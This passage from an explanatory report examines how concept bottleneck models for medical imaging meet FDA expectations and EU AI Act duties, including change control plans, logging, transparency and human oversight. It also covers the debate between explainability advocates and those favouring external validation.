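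If a screen shows "irregular margin: 0.67", the manufacturer has to explain in the labelling whether the number is a probability, the share of readers who would agree, or a score with neither meaning. FDA regards misunderstood information as a risk that the manufacturer has to assess and control.

The risk assessment should also cover corrections. Simulated corrections by Bunnell and colleagues showed that a radiologist could use the correction box exactly as intended and get a worse result. FDA recommends evaluating whether users consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply the device's information, which can't be tested with a simulation that inserts stored labels.

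The table lists what a bottleneck could add to a US submission. The tests in the third column are inferred from the failures described in earlier sections, and FDA does not prescribe them for concepts.

| What FDA looks for | What a bottleneck could supply | Test that would have to support it | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basis that clinicians can review (software outside device regulation) | The findings behind each recommendation and their weights | The model's own answers; leakage scores | Disclosure of the inputs and data |
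| A full model description | Separate accounts of the encoder, the label predictor and any side channel | Zeroing the concepts | Performance tests at independent sites |
| A sound reference standard | A standard and an agreement figure for each finding | Concept AUC against fresh readings from several clinicians | A reference standard for the diagnosis |
| Information that users understand | Findings in the users' own vocabulary | Usability tests that include corrections | Labelling on limits and subgroup performance |

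### Changing the concept list after authorisation

A manufacturer may want to add or redefine a finding once the device is on the market. It can describe certain changes in advance in a *predetermined change control plan* and, if FDA authorises the plan, make those changes without a new application for each. FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance for AI-Enabled Device Software*. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* summarises another final version, which FDA issued in August 2025.

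How this applies to concept sets has to be inferred, and it probably depends on the kind of change. Retraining the encoder on more films, while keeping the same findings and definitions, fits such a plan best. The manufacturer could state in advance how well the model must predict each finding and how much leakage is acceptable.

Adding a finding is harder. If a knee model has no concept for cysts, its manufacturer could plan to add one when it has enough examples, and specify the definition, the readers and the minimum AUC beforehand. But a plan to add whatever findings later prove useful would give FDA nothing specific to evaluate.

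The training procedure determines how much of the old evidence still applies when the manufacturer adds a finding. Adding cysts to a jointly trained model means retraining all of it, which may change the narrowing and osteophyte activations. If the manufacturer freezes the existing encoder and trains a separate one for cysts, the ten old activations stay identical for every film. A reviewer can confirm this by rerunning the old test set. The concept tests for the ten old findings then remain valid, and only the new finding, the label predictor and the final grades need new evidence.

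A change to a concept's definition is the easiest to overlook, because the screen looks the same afterwards. If a manufacturer stops counting faint haze as a lung opacity, and 10 per cent of X-rays show only faint haze, the share of X-rays reported as showing opacity falls by up to 10 percentage points, although the patients have not changed. A clinician who compares a new film with last year's report could mistake the new definition for an improvement in the patient's lungs. The manufacturer would need to relabel the test films, update the device's labelling and note the date of the change in patients' records.

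### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties to those in the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. As adopted in 2024, it counts an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The Medical Device Regulation requires that assessment for most diagnostic software. The manufacturer can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the device assessment.

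These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that device law and similar legislation already regulate.

Four articles are most relevant to a concept bottleneck. *Article 11* requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, how the developer obtained and labelled the data, the test results and any changes planned in advance.

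*Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric systems but not for those of medical devices. A log could therefore comply without recording the unrounded concept values that a reviewer needs to reconstruct an output.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for a *deployer*, such as a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its limitations and the measures for human oversight.

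Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output.

A radiologist can disregard any model's output, even if the model gives no reasons. A concept bottleneck also lets her change one finding and keep the rest of the calculation. This is useful only if the recalculated answer follows from the finding she changed. If confirming a correct finding can reverse the diagnosis, as in the mammogram example, she is not overseeing the model effectively.

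| AI Act duty | What a bottleneck could supply | Test that would have to support it | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, documentation | A definition, data source and test result for each finding | Concept AUC at new sites; leakage scores | The clinical evaluation that device law requires |
| Article 12, logging | Concept values and corrections for each case | Recomputing stored outputs from the log | Follow-up of patients' actual diagnoses |
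| Article 13, transparency | The findings behind an output | Zeroing; the model's own answers | Instructions on accuracy and limitations |
| Article 14, oversight | A way to dispute one finding | Partial corrections, made by clinicians | Trained staff with the time and authority to disagree |

### The proposal to imitate a medical team

*Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a comment article in *Nature*, argues that concept bottlenecks are well suited to the AI Act. Its model is the meeting at which specialists plan treatment for cancer and other complex conditions. Few clinicians can interpret both a scan and a pathology slide, so the team discusses concepts that all its members understand, such as the tumour's site, stage and grade, or the patient's age and frailty. The article proposes that clinical AI should justify its predictions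 in the same terms.

Banerji and colleagues also argue that existing alternatives are poorly suited to oversight. A heatmap can reveal an obvious mistake, such as a skin model that relies on a doctor's pen marks. But when a heatmap highlights the mole itself, even an experienced dermatologist may not know whether the highlighted pixels are clinically meaningful. Models restricted to fixed rules are easier to follow, but the researchers expect them to perform poorly in complicated cases, where doctors most need help.

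With a concept bottleneck, the team could compare the model's findings with its own. If the model assigns the wrong tumour stage, the team has good reason not to rely on its prediction and can correct the stage. This comparison is better suited to a meeting than to a clinician working alone, because the radiologist can check the findings from the scan and the pathologist can check the grade. However, a correct stage does not show that the prediction depends on the stage.

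Chakraborti also co-wrote the study by Parisini and colleagues, which adds the missing qualification that clinicians can't meaningfully supervise a model whose concepts leak. The regulatory case for concept bottlenecks therefore applies only to models that have passed leakage tests.

Banerji and colleagues also favour models with a separate channel for "unknown concepts", which would show how far a prediction depends on information that the named findings do not explain. They suggest flagging or discarding predictions that rely heavily on this channel, and say the AI Act requires this. That claim goes further than Article 14, which requires that people be able to disregard an output but sets no rule about unexplained information. Flagging these predictions for a closer look is easier to justify than discarding them, which could do harm if the channel had detected a cancer that the listed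 findings missed.

The technical standards that most manufacturers will probably use to show compliance were still in development when the article appeared in March 2025. The article gives no evidence that a notified body would accept concept explanations as proof of oversight, and it names no authorised device that uses a concept bottleneck.

### Is validated performance enough?

Other researchers doubt that regulators should ask for explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that present methods can't reassure a clinician about an individual decision. A heatmap shows her which part of an image was important to the network's output, but she has to guess which feature there mattered. She may well assume it was the one she would have relied on herself. They recommend thorough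 validation instead. Banerji and colleagues cite this paper for the weaknesses of heatmaps, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether anything better is available.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument to regulators in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original, so they may not be the real reasons for the original model's output. Babic and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on whether a device is safe and effective when its users operate it, and that some higher-risk devices should undergo well-designed clinical trials.

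The label predictor in a concept bottleneck doesn't imitate another model, because it computes the diagnosis from the concept activations. But the encoder that produces those activations is still an opaque network, and its outputs carry clinical names. A radiologist who reads "spiculated margin" supplies the meaning herself, much as she does when she looks at a heatmap. The argument of Babic and colleagues applies in full to systems such as MedCBR, in which a language model writes the explanation after a separate calculation has produced the prediction.

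A stronger reply is that validation has limits. FDA warns in its draft that a model can learn irrelevant features, such as a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas, and that this is particularly hard to notice if the validation data contain the same feature. Suppose that a clinic's test set holds 200 melanomas and 800 harmless moles, with a ruler in 160 of the melanoma photographs and 80 of the others. A model that classifies a photograph as melanoma whenever it contains a ruler would be right on 880 of the 1,000. The same model would classify every mole as melanoma at a clinic where staff include a ruler in every photograph.

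In a concept bottleneck, the mistake might appear as a false finding. If the "irregular streaks" activation responds to rulers, a dermatologist at the second clinic will see streaks reported on plain moles and have a specific reason to distrust the device. But the ruler might instead change only the exact value of the activation in lesions that do have streaks. Every displayed finding would then be correct, and the dermatologist could not detect the mistake from them.

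Testing at the second clinic would reveal the poor performance in both situations. FDA recommends test data from sites not involved in development, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. External validation is therefore the better way to discover that a device fails. Concepts can help explain the failure and sometimes let a clinician catch it in an individual patient.

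Bouzinier and colleagues take a third position, that developers should validate the decision logic before anyone uses it. They argue that narrative explanations can obscure how a complex model reaches its decisions, and that developers should formally check which kinds of evidence each rule may use. For a concept bottleneck, such a check could confirm that the label predictor receives only approved findings, but not what information the encoder has put into the values of those findings.

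Regulators could resolve much of the dispute by treating the explanation as a part of the device that has to work. One group of clinicians could use the model with its concepts displayed and another could use it without them, on cases that include many of the model's errors. The manufacturer could then report how often each group overruled the model when it was wrong and when it was right. If the group with concepts caught more errors without rejecting more correct answers, that would be evidence of the performance Babic and colleagues ask for, and of effective oversight under Article 14. If that group only became more confident, the concept display would be a risk for the manufacturer to control.
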